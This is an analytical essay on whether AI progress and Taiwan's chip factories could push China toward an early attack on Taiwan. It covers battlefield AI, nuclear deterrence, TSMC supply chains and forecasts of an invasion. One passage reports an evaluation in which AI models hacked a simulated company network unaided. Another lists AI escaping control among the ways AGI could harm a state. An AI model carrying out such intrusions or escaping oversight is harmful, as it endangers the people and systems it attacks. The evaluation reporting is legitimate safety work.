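### Hiding and finding

The RAND team expects hiding on the battlefield to remain possible and perhaps to get easier, even though AI can sort through satellite images and radar signals faster than any human. It describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. An earlier article in War on the Rocks called such systems "automated deception planners".

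Hiders may be able to keep up with finders because combining data from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Hiders can make the problem bigger by adding cheap decoys. More computing power helps the finder but does not guarantee an answer in time.

This would probably help the defenders against a landing on Taiwan. To protect its fleet, the PLA would have to find mobile missile launchers in Taiwan's mountains and cities, as well as submarines and aircraft spread across the western Pacific. The defenders would be looking for large ships whose destination they already knew. They could still waste many of their missiles on decoys, and China could disguise preparations for an attack as another exercise.

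### Who decides, and who can break into the network

The RAND team thinks that mission command, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, will still be the best arrangement, even though AI might seem to allow one headquarters to run a whole war. The team reasons that headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. AI can help both think faster, but it can't supply information that never reaches them.

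Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future*, found that some PLA researchers favour mission command because they expect future wars to put growing demands on commanders. But Beijing prefers centralised political control of its armed forces. That control would be hard to maintain during a landing, when units would lose contact with headquarters and have to improvise. Xi could let junior officers decide more, but they might then act more aggressively than he wanted in a crisis. American forces have an advantage here, and Taiwan's would share it if their scattered units learned to fight without orders from Taipei.

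A lead in AI models matters most directly in cyber operations, because new hacking tools don't have to be built in a factory. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A military network in wartime would be harder to break into, but these results suggest that AI hacking is not a distant prospect.

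The RAND team expects AI to eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers, because it can write software with fewer flaws. But old software will take years to replace, and flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's public record of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. Attackers may therefore have the advantage for the next few years.

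Fearon points out that this could discourage war. A commander who suspects that the enemy is inside his networks can't be sure that any complicated operation will work, and an amphibious invasion is one of the most complicated. But Fearon adds that if one side could find every intrusion into its own systems while disabling the other side's command network, its conventional forces would be much more powerful, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to achieve it, they would have a reason to attack first, but they would also have the less drastic option of repairing their networks.

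### The claim that AGI would be decisive

Each side can see and respond to the changes discussed so far, but some writers expect AGI to be different. Zweibelson (2026) predicts in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that AI exceeding human abilities will arrive within about a decade and bring "an immediate and total disruption" to strategy and war. A country that alone had such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

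Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out what would have to be true. They discuss superintelligence because it offers the clearest case, and they name two conditions:

- Superintelligence must bring an extremely fast or sudden leap in military power. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or interfere before the leader's advantage became decisive.
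- It must undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities has not lost decisively.

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want the United States to race for superintelligence already assume these conditions will be met, and that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. They do not argue that the assumptions are correct. If China also believed that the winner would dominate, it would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might risk war to stop it. In their view, the United States could avoid that risk only if China did not understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or China thought it could win the race itself.

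This is close to the argument about Taiwan. Katzke and Futerman list chip factories alongside data centres as likely targets, and suggest that a rival might hope to keep a limited attack from becoming a full war. But the argument holds only under demanding conditions. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz questions the assumptions that a country either has AGI or lacks it, and that having it would cause an immediate jump in military power. The delays described above are a reason to share his doubt, except perhaps about cyber operations.

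### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon answers the claim about nuclear weapons. He argues that even a superintelligent AI would be unlikely to let its owner conquer a nuclear-armed state. The AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

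A disarming first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. If a plan depended on 1,000 separate steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, it would have only a 37% chance of succeeding. An attacker could build in some spare capacity, but it would not know the true odds for each step, and Fearon does not see how an AI could reliably estimate them.

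The defender could also keep making the problem harder by adding decoys or moving its launchers at random. No AI could predict those random moves without information it had no way of getting. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that the sensor problem may be impossible for any computer to solve in practice.

Fearon thinks hacking the enemy's command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect nuclear systems from other networks more thoroughly than they do now, and send orders using printed tables of random codes.

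Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely. An enemy can overwhelm missile defences with decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon also asks why a government could not bring small nuclear devices into a country if smugglers can bring in large quantities of drugs.

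Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection even a small nuclear arsenal gives. The country has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States, with better weapons of almost every kind, has not been able to remove its government or make it disarm. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He likens a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the stronger one.

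If he is right, American AGI would not let Washington dictate terms to Beijing on matters China considers vital, and Taiwan is probably one of them. L would then be much smaller than it seems to people who expect a decisive advantage. China could address the remaining worry better by building more missiles, submarines and decoys than by invading Taiwan, and Katzke and Futerman note that it is already expanding its nuclear forces.

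Fearon's argument is less conclusive about a war in the Strait, because the United States could defeat a landing without invading China or destroying its nuclear weapons. It would have to sink ships, and AI might help with that. Fearon accepts that whoever first exploits AGI on the battlefield may be able to take territory, or prevent its capture, where the stakes for a nuclear opponent are limited. In his example, China uses better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American bases in the region are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles.

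His case also depends on China having time to respond, since a state needs some years to build submarines and rework its command system. A sudden American breakthrough could leave China exposed in the meantime. Fearon thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike would be unlikely even then, but he worries that each side's fear of the other could grow in a crisis. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a leader who wrongly believes a rival can disarm him may still go to war because of that belief.

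### The American debate about striking Chinese data centres

Jacob Stokes takes a wider view of power in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He does not predict AGI but assumes that it is close or already exists, and asks how the United States or China could gain or lose from it. He proposes five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
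- influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- AI that escapes control or pursues the wrong goals on a large scale
- the political effects that follow from all this.

Getting AGI first might harm a country as well as help it, since an AI that escaped control could weaken the country that built it, and so could political upheaval. Stokes also stresses that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A government would have to find valuable uses for it that cost less than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail.

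Despite these doubts, Stokes recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. The options he discusses include diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes, but journalists concentrated on the strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on his proposal under a headline about attacks on Chinese data centres. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He advised the government only to study strikes.

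The idea soon reached Chinese readers through 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, which attacked it in September 2026 and wrote that competition in technology is no reason to declare war. The site acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers.

Proposals like this one could affect Chinese thinking more than any particular model does. If American strategists consider AGI worth a strike on China, officials in Beijing may conclude that Washington expects it to be decisive and would use it against them. That conclusion would raise L even if Fearon is right about the technology, and it fits RAND's view that the country with AGI is the more likely attacker. A Chinese leader who took the threat seriously would have good reason to protect China's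 data centres, but invading Taiwan would not protect them and would give Washington an excuse to strike.

### Whether a later attack would be harder

Until about 2028, AI will probably change China's odds only slightly, because the two sides would fight mainly with ships, aircraft and missiles they already have or have ordered. The main exception is cyber operations, where the odds could shift within months and outsiders would struggle to tell which side had gained. American hacking tools could hurt China, but Taiwan's networks are also exposed, and the attacker can choose when to use the vulnerabilities it has found.

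Between about 2028 and the early 2030s, AI's effect is likely to be larger and to depend on the kind of attack. If Taiwan and the United States get their drones in large numbers and learn to use them, a landing will become harder. If they are slow, Chinese factories could give the PLA the advantage in numbers. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, warns that American forces will have "shrinking windows of superiority" if their rivals build and adapt autonomous weapons faster. A blockade may well become easier to enforce over the same years, which would give Beijing a reason to wait and to choose a blockade over a landing.

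No one can usefully give odds for the period after that if AGI arrives. China would have time to adapt if AGI came gradually, but a sudden arrival could be dangerous for it. Even then, adoption delays would still apply to ships and factories, unless AGI greatly shortened those too.

In the worked example, Beijing already expected to gain from a war, so a fall in its chance of success from 0.7 to 0.65 was enough to make it attack now. AI could easily change the odds by that much. But the closing-window argument requires the odds to move against China, and nobody can yet say with confidence whether they would. The clearest threat to a Chinese landing is large numbers of cheap drones. Most of these do not need a frontier model, so Taiwan could buy them even if Chinese AI were level with America's.

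## Working out what an attack would do to the supply of AI chips

In the worked example, r is the share of the loss from American AI that an attack on Taiwan would avert. Its value depends on what happens to the island's chip factories. Beijing could aim to capture them and make chips for China, or to deny their output to the United States, which it could do even if the factories were destroyed. Much of the debate is about capture, but the closing-window argument requires only that an attack deny the United States those chips.

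### The argument for acting before about 2030

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, set out the argument for denial in detail. It has four steps:

- American export controls have cut China off from the best chips made in Taiwan. Smuggling does not make up the shortfall, and Chinese substitutes perform worse and are hard to produce in quantity.
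- The United States still depends on Taiwan. TSMC makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips there, and the narrow American lead in AI models rests largely on them.
- This dependence will shrink as TSMC's plants abroad take on more of the work, though the United States is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence before 2030.
- Cutting off Taiwan's chips would therefore do the most damage to American AI in the next few years, and would give China a chance to catch up or pull ahead.

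Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not say that Beijing reasons this way. They think it is debatable whether Xi expects AGI soon, and argue only that faster American progress, continued controls and heated talk in Washington could force him to reconsider. They say politics will remain the main factor in China's decisions about Taiwan, with AI as an added incentive. In the worked example, rL would therefore tip a decision that already depended mostly on V and C.

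An essay on the news site Domino Theory similarly argues that China's shortage of computing power may be narrowing its window. It points out that every Chinese exercise around Taiwan encircles the same fabs, but this is weak evidence because any exercise around Taiwan would, whatever its purpose. The essay also cites Chen Wenling, an economist from a think tank under China's main planning agency. In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, she argued publicly that Beijing should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. Her remark shows that some people near the Chinese government have thought of the fabs as a target, but not that anyone there wants to attack them to slow American AI.

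### Whether Beijing still wants the fabs

Sherry Hsiao disagrees with much of this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026. She argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Chinese leaders wanted the island long before large language models existed, and they would want it even if it brought no economic benefit. China also seems to be planning to do without Taiwan's fabs. Its regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. Hsiao reasons that a government hoping to seize TSMC's capacity would not be reducing its own companies' reliance on it.

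This is a good argument against capture as a motive, but it is weaker against denial and may even support it. If Chinese companies no longer used TSMC, China would lose less when the fabs stopped, which would lower C. The proposal would therefore remove one deterrent to an attack, but it is not evidence of a plan for one, since Beijing has wanted to make its own chips for years.

Some of Hsiao's other evidence supports Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. She finds that the American AI industry has become more dependent on Taiwan, and doubts that new factories in the United States will make much difference before the competition with China reaches "a decisive stage". She disagrees with them mainly about how much this matters to Beijing, and the disagreement is fairly small because they also put politics first.

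### What the silicon shield is supposed to do

The idea of a silicon shield combines two kinds of dependence. China buys chips from Taiwan, so a war would damage its own economy. The United States and its allies depend on Taiwan too, which gives them a reason to defend it.

In 2023, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* concluded that it would not. It accepted that this reliance would make a war more damaging to China, but argued that Beijing cares more about keeping unification possible. For example, China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, regardless of the economic damage. But in that case China would be reacting to what it saw as a provocation. If Beijing were choosing when to start a war, partly to slow American AI, the added damage might be enough reason to wait.

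Export controls have weakened Taiwan's "silicon shield" but not removed it. China can't lose access to chips it is already barred from buying, but it still buys large numbers of less advanced chips for phones, cars and machinery. In 2023 it was importing more than $400 billion worth of chips of all kinds a year from around the world.

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) say they think most people misunderstand how the shield works. A large volume of trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, they point out, and Russia then found other buyers for its energy. An invader can also seize oil, gas and farmland and use them. Chips are different because no country controls every stage of making them. Pham and Scholten call the whole network of suppliers a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of interlocked shields. They argue that if TSMC could run entirely on Taiwanese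 inputs, its fabs would give China a reason to invade, because China could reach the technological frontier by seizing them.

### Why captured fabs would probably not run

Pham and Scholten list many of the foreign inputs TSMC needs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* adds the American companies that make other essential tools.

| Input | Main suppliers |
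|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML (Netherlands), using light sources from TRUMPF and optics from Zeiss (both German) |
| Tools that lay down very thin layers of material or find tiny defects | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States) |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States) and Siemens (Germany) |
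| Light-sensitive coatings and other speciality chemicals | Japanese companies |

Mark Liu said when he was TSMC's chairman that "nobody can control TSMC by force". If China seized the company, Washington and its allies could refuse to supply it, and the new owners could not then maintain the captured machines, let alone keep up with competitors. ASML and TSMC have also reportedly developed a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely.

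China would also need TSMC's staff. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, much of the company's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that only a few people hold. The post predicts that China would have great difficulty winning these people's cooperation after a war.

Capturing the fabs could still benefit China, since its engineers could study the machines and some of TSMC's staff might work for it. The benefit would be greater if China could supply the missing inputs itself. Pham and Scholten cite estimates that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030, so a government that wanted the fabs for its own use would do better to wait.

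None of this protects the fabs from an attacker who only wants to stop production. Some Americans have proposed destroying them. A 2021 article in the US Army War College's quarterly recommended threatening to do so to make Taiwan less attractive to China. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, later took up the idea. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the threat would not deter Beijing, which wants Taiwan for other reasons, and would help Chinese propaganda. In 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". If Beijing's aim were to deprive American AI companies of chips, the threat would be counterproductive, because carrying it out would achieve that aim.

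### How much of the supply comes from Taiwan

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that "virtually all" of the advanced chips that train and run the leading AI models come from Taiwan. American companies would still depend on Taiwan if they switched away from Nvidia. Hsiao notes that AMD's competing AI system also relies on Taiwanese suppliers, and that OpenAI turned to TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house chip.

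To make AI chips, TSMC prints many copies of a chip on a disc of silicon called a wafer and cuts them apart. It then has to mount the pieces next to high-bandwidth memory and connect them, a step called advanced packaging. Without this step, a factory can produce finished wafers but have no AI chips to sell.

Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in July 2026 that TSMC had advanced packaging plants at six sites in Taiwan and orders into 2027 for CoWoS, its main packaging method for AI chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the same month that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He said he would welcome it if customers could use a rival packaging method. Many of the companies that assemble AI servers are also in Taiwan, and Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin,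 relies on 150 partners there.

### When the Arizona plants will make a difference

TSMC is spending $265 billion on a group of factories in Phoenix, Arizona. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology by a length in nanometres (nm), and a lower number means a more advanced process. The schedule, as of December 2026, is roughly this:

- The first fab has made 4 nm chips in large numbers since late 2024, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports. Nvidia's AI chips use this class of technology, but so do phones, and Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026.
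- The second fab should begin making 3 nm chips in volume in the third quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). The original plan was 2028, but American customers urged TSMC to hurry, Focus Taiwan reported.
- The third fab is due to receive its equipment in September 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC hopes to make 2 nm and more advanced chips there by the end of the decade.
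- TSMC has started preparing the site for a fourth fab, and it broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 without giving a date for production.
- The first packaging plant is at an early stage of construction. A TSMC executive said in April that the company aimed to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. TSMC's plans include two packaging plants in Arizona, and it has also signed a ten-year agreement to use the services of Amkor, an American packaging company, Wallstreetcn reported.

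China's ability to deny chips to American AI companies by attacking Taiwan depends more on when TSMC can package chips in the United States than on when the next fab opens. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted in 2025 that chips made in Arizona would have to go back to Taiwan for finishing until TSMC could package them in the United States. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, the United States will be able to finish a useful number of AI chips at home in about 2028 or 2029, slightly earlier than Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expected.

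Most production will stay in Taiwan even as TSMC expands abroad. Wallstreetcn reported in October that TSMC plans to build 13 new advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional 100 Billion Investment in Arizona*, Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips once all the announced fabs are complete. Trump has said he expects the United States to account for half of chip manufacturing by the time he leaves office in 2029, but TSMC's schedule does not support that expectation.

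The dependence on Taiwan will therefore shrink over many years rather than end in 2030. In Powell's model, a gradual change is less likely to cause a war than a sudden one. But even a small American supply could matter a great deal in a contest with China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, so American plants that could supply 10% of Nvidia's output would produce about two and a half times as much as Huawei.

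The new plants also give Beijing a reason to wait. Pham and Scholten argue that if the United States can make enough chips at home, it will be less willing to defend Taiwan. That would raise q(later), the chance that a later attack succeeds. As time passes, the Arizona plants make an attack less useful for slowing American AI but perhaps more likely to win the island, which by almost every account matters more to Beijing.

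### What each side would have left

An attack on Taiwan would not affect the chips already in American data centres. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15%, according to figures cited by Pham and Scholten, though the Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain. American companies could keep using those chips to train models and serve customers, but they would lose most of the growth they were counting on.

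The size of this stock is a stronger reason for haste than the Arizona schedule. American companies are adding chips quickly, so each year of waiting leaves more computing power in the United States that an attack on Taiwan could not remove. A Chinese leader who thought AGI required a certain amount of computing power would want to act before American companies had installed it. But nobody knows what that amount is, or whether there is one, so he could not tell how long he had or whether he was already too late.

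An attack would cost China some of its own chip supply. Much of its existing computing power comes from chips made in Taiwan, obtained directly or through Nvidia, and in a war Washington would stop any remaining sales and crack down harder on smuggling. Chinese developers would also lose whatever access they still had to rented Nvidia chips abroad and to American models that they could distill. The November 2026 restrictions have already put much of this at risk, so China has less to lose than it did a year earlier.

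Chinese chip factories would probably suffer less than Taiwan's. The LessWrong post argues that the United States would have a hard time stopping them without bombing them, and that they might well survive a war that was not mainly about AI. They would still have trouble getting foreign parts, chemicals and memory.

### How far a cut-off would set each side back

Published estimates of the delay are rough and far apart. The LessWrong post cites one report that gives other companies 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another discussion that predicts global microprocessor production would be at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the first concerns how soon competitors could match TSMC's technology and the second concerns total world output. The author calls his thoughts mostly speculation and asks for someone to model the question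 properly.

TSMC's own experience suggests something in between. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a new technology and product, prepare the factories and reach high output. But a company that already has a building can move faster. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 and expects volume production about two years later.

If the United States lost Taiwan's chips, it could probably get some new supply within about two years from plants that are already running or nearly ready, but full replacement would take at least five. Toolmakers could help by redirecting machines built for Taiwan to American, South Korean and Japanese fabs. But losing their research base and many of their suppliers would slow the Arizona plants.

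A simple illustration shows what a two-year cut-off could do to the balance between the two countries. Apart from the starting shares, the numbers are assumptions:

- The world begins with 100 units of computing power, of which the United States has 74 and China has 15.
- In peacetime, the American total doubles every year.
- Chinese factories add 4 units in the first year and 8 in the second, whether or not there is a war. The 4 is one twenty-fifth of the 100 units that the world would add in a peacetime year, in line with Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

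| Situation after two years | United States | China | American advantage | Advantage in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, and China keeps pace by buying and renting foreign chips | 296 | 60 | 4.9 times | 2.3 |
| Peace, but China has only its own new chips | 296 | 27 | 11 times | 3.5 |
| War, and the United States gets no new chips | 74 | 27 | 2.7 times | 1.5 |
| War, but the United States gets a tenth of the new chips it expected | 96 | 27 | 3.6 times | 1.8 |

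If the United States got no new chips, it would end up two years behind its own peacetime schedule for computing power. Its AI would probably be delayed by less, because models also improve through better methods. China would still have far less computing power than the United States. If Chinese output kept doubling and the United States still got no new chips, China would catch up only at the end of the fourth year.

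Estimating r from this requires an assumption about how much computing power is worth. A crude one is that each doubling helps about equally, which has been roughly true of AI so far. On that assumption, a complete cut-off would remove a little over a third of the American advantage if China could otherwise have bought and rented foreign chips, and almost three-fifths if it could not. If the United States still got a tenth of its expected chips, these figures would fall to about a fifth and a little under a half.

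In the third case of the worked example, Beijing attacked if r was above 0.25, but only above 0.625 if China had a good peaceful way to reduce its losses. The illustration puts r between about 0.2 and 0.6, so a cut-off in the chip supply could be large enough to matter. It also suggests that access to foreign chips would discourage an attack, because a war would do less to improve China's relative position and China would have a better alternative to war.

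But these values describe the balance after two years, whereas China would start a preventive war for fear of becoming permanently weaker. Delaying American growth would prevent that only if China used the time to overtake the United States or make itself safe. Otherwise American growth would resume when new fabs opened, probably with much more government money and a public that now regarded China as an enemy. Beijing would then have postponed the loss it feared and made Washington more likely to exploit its lead. Over a decade, r could easily be close to zero or negative.

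The best reason to think r might be higher is the record of Chinese AI companies. They have stayed within months of the American frontier with much less computing power, so they might catch up if the American advantage shrank further. But a war would end the chip rentals and distillation that helped them keep up.

### Invasion, blockade and sabotage

An invasion would probably cause the longest cut-off in chip supply. The LessWrong post predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in a shooting war. Even undamaged fabs would probably stop, because they need steady power, imported chemicals and staff who can get to work. Beijing could not easily restore production, so it might have no chips to offer if it later wanted to trade them for a peace settlement.

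A blockade would leave the fabs intact and let Beijing decide how long to cut off the supply of chips. It would have to stop aircraft as well as ships, since chips are light and valuable enough to fly out. A blockade of a few weeks would hardly slow American AI, because companies would still have their existing chips and those already on the way. It would need to last many months to have much effect, which would give the United States time to respond with force.

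Beijing might gain more from a blockade by using it to bargain. The LessWrong post suggests that Washington might agree to relax its export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML, in return for an end to the blockade. Such a deal would reduce L by helping Chinese AI rather than slowing American AI, and would work only if the fabs survived. Pham and Scholten think the threat of losing foreign technology could also deter a blockade, as long as other governments make clear in advance what would trigger retaliation.

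Sabotage would harm China much less than open force would. Domino Theory suggests that cyberattacks using AI could disrupt TSMC's production, and so slow American AI, without the political consequences of an open attack. Packaging would be an obvious target, because it already limits the supply of finished AI chips. But the damage would probably last only weeks or months, and TSMC would improve its defences after the first attack. The United States might also retaliate against Chinese fabs. If China disabled TSMC's factories and the United States disabled China's, the United States would keep its advantage in chips already installed.

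China can also put pressure on chipmakers without an attack. It has restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see this as a sign that Beijing is increasingly willing to target American supply chains, though they add that this kind of leverage may weaken over time.

A government that cared only about slowing American AI would try sabotage or export restrictions long before an invasion. These measures would avert less of L, but they would do China a small fraction of the harm, and Beijing could stop them if they went badly. An invasion is the better choice only for a government that also wants Taiwan itself enough to accept most of the harm a war would do to China.

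## Weighing the other reasons for haste or patience

How much Beijing wants Taiwan, and what it would give up to get it (V and C in the worked example), depends mostly on things other than AI. Analysts were arguing about whether time favoured China long before anyone linked Taiwan to AGI. Bernier and Gold (2003), in *China's Closing Window of Opportunity*, called the idea that time favoured China "fatally flawed". They thought Taiwan was most vulnerable in that decade, and that the real danger of an attack lay then rather than in the next. China attacked in neither decade. Washington and Taipei may have prevented a war by taking some of the precautions that Bernier and Gold recommended, but the episode also shows that a plausible closing window can pass without a war.

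### Whether China has peaked

Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, think the danger of war comes when a state's relative power has peaked and will soon fade. Many people expect it earlier, when a rising state overtakes an established one. Brands and Beckley cite Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as examples, and they believe China has reached the same point. Beckley (2023), in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, finds this pattern across the past 150 years. Fast growth gives a country the means to challenge others, and a long slowdown then motivates its leaders to try to revive its rise through aggression.

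China's economic troubles are real. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* puts the hidden debt of Chinese local governments at 70 trillion yuan ($9.8 trillion), more than twice Germany's annual output. But it does not conclude that China has peaked. A country can slow down and still gain on its rivals, and nobody can be sure of a peak until well after it has passed. Foreign Affairs' *China Hasn’t Reached the Peak of Its Power* argues that Beijing has time to wait.

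The historical comparisons are also disputed. Brands and Beckley developed their argument in the book *Danger Zone*. Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomed the book's attention to China's slowdown but questioned its claim that the coming decade would resemble the years before 1914 and 1941.

Japan's case is closer to the argument about AI, because Japan attacked after the United States cut off a vital supply. Japan bought most of its oil from American companies, and after the 1941 embargo its navy faced running out of fuel within about two years. Japan went to war partly to seize oilfields in South-East Asia. American chip controls slow Chinese AI companies, but they do not threaten to immobilise the PLA. Taiwan's chip factories, unlike the oilfields, would probably stop running if China captured them.

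Even if China has peaked, its leaders may not think so. The Taipei Times quoted the political scientist Evan Medeiros in 2024 as saying that Xi still believes China is rising and that many of the Chinese elite think the United States is in terminal decline. In their view, even a slowing China is closing the gap. Xi may be less confident in private, and in January 2026 he listed the shrinking population among China's key problems. But to agree with Brands and Beckley that China has peaked, he would have to reject much of what his party teaches about the direction of history.

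A slowdown could also make China more aggressive without leading to war. In Lawfare, Beckley (2023) argues that peaking powers often become aggressive economically as well as militarily. China's subsidised exports and its restrictions on rare earths might result from the pressure he describes.

### Whether deterrence is weakest before 2030

McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Deterrence Gap*, a study published by the US Army War College, try to avoid guessing at Xi's psychology. They conclude with moderate confidence that China will probably invade Taiwan within ten years, and put the chance at the higher end of a 51% to 80% range. Most specialists disagree. In a survey that McKinney and Harris cite, 63% thought an invasion was possible within ten years, but only 10% thought it was likely.

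Their argument rests on four trends:

- The "One China" formulas, which let Beijing, Taipei and Washington live with their disagreement over Taiwan's status, are losing their force.
- China's economy is slowing, which weakens the Communist Party's claim to rule.
- Export controls are cutting China out of the global chip supply chain, while the United States is building more of its own fabs.
- China has a military advantage that it may later lose.

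In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)*, McKinney says that the long military modernisation China began in the 1990s produced results around 2014. The United States, Japan and Taiwan are now responding, but he expects their programmes to take about 15 years as well. China's rivals will still be catching up until around 2030, when the American B-21 bomber and Columbia-class submarine and Japan's new missile forces should be ready. McKinney compares this with Germany in 1914, whose planners calculated that they could not win a two-front war once Russia finished enlarging its army in 1917.

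This version of the closing-window argument is stronger than most because it is based on specific weapons and arrival dates. But the PLA will keep improving too, so Chinese leaders may not expect to be worse off in 2030. They may also expect the American programmes to run late, as Replicator did, which would give them less reason to hurry.

Harris adds a political reason for haste. The more American leaders describe Taiwan as essential to the defence of the region, the more Beijing may fear that in five or ten years Washington will recognise an independent Taiwan and promise to protect it. This is the same motive as in Fearon's model.

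Nearly three years have passed without an invasion since McKinney and Harris estimated a 75% chance of one within ten years, which is weak evidence against their estimate. Spread evenly, that risk is about 13% a year, which leaves a 66% chance of no invasion in three years. A sceptic who put the ten-year risk at 10% would have put that chance at 97%. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally plausible should now give McKinney and Harris's about a 40% chance of being the right one. The update should be smaller if the risk is concentrated in the late 2020s, as they think it may be.

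### Moore's 13 indicators

Gregory Moore, a professor of government at Patrick Henry College in Virginia, gives an even shorter timeline. In *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, an article for the US Air Force's Air University, he imagines Xi watching 13 dials and asks whether China would gain or lose by waiting on each. He finds that only two, the PLA's preparedness and China's weak economy, favour delay, while the other 11 favour early action. He concludes that an invasion is likely within one to three years, and more likely than not before the party congress in autumn 2027.

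Two of the 11 indicators concern semiconductors, but none concerns AI itself. Moore treats chips mainly as something that Chinese manufacturers and exporters need, and he thinks seizing TSMC would be most valuable if China did it soon. His forecast therefore doesn't support the claim that Beijing would hurry because it fears American AI, and an invasion in 2027 would fit his argument whether or not China's leaders were thinking about AGI.

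The table groups the 11 indicators by subject and gives a reason to doubt each group.

| Subject | Moore's indicators | Why he thinks sooner is better | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Taiwan's importance as a producer; China's growing need | TSMC's foreign plants will make its Taiwanese ones less valuable within two or three years | Most of TSMC's advanced capacity will stay in Taiwan, and captured fabs would probably not run |
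| American support | Growing commitment; no joint exercises yet | The United States will arm and train Taiwan better | Trump has held back a $14 billion arms package |
| Hypersonic missiles, which are fast and hard to intercept | China's lead; American efforts to catch up | China's lead will shrink | China can improve its missiles too |
| Relations with Washington | Their poor state; Xi's belief that the United States is hostile | China has little goodwill left to lose, and American support for Taiwan may grow | Xi and Trump met in both Beijing and Washington in 2026, so China may have more to lose |
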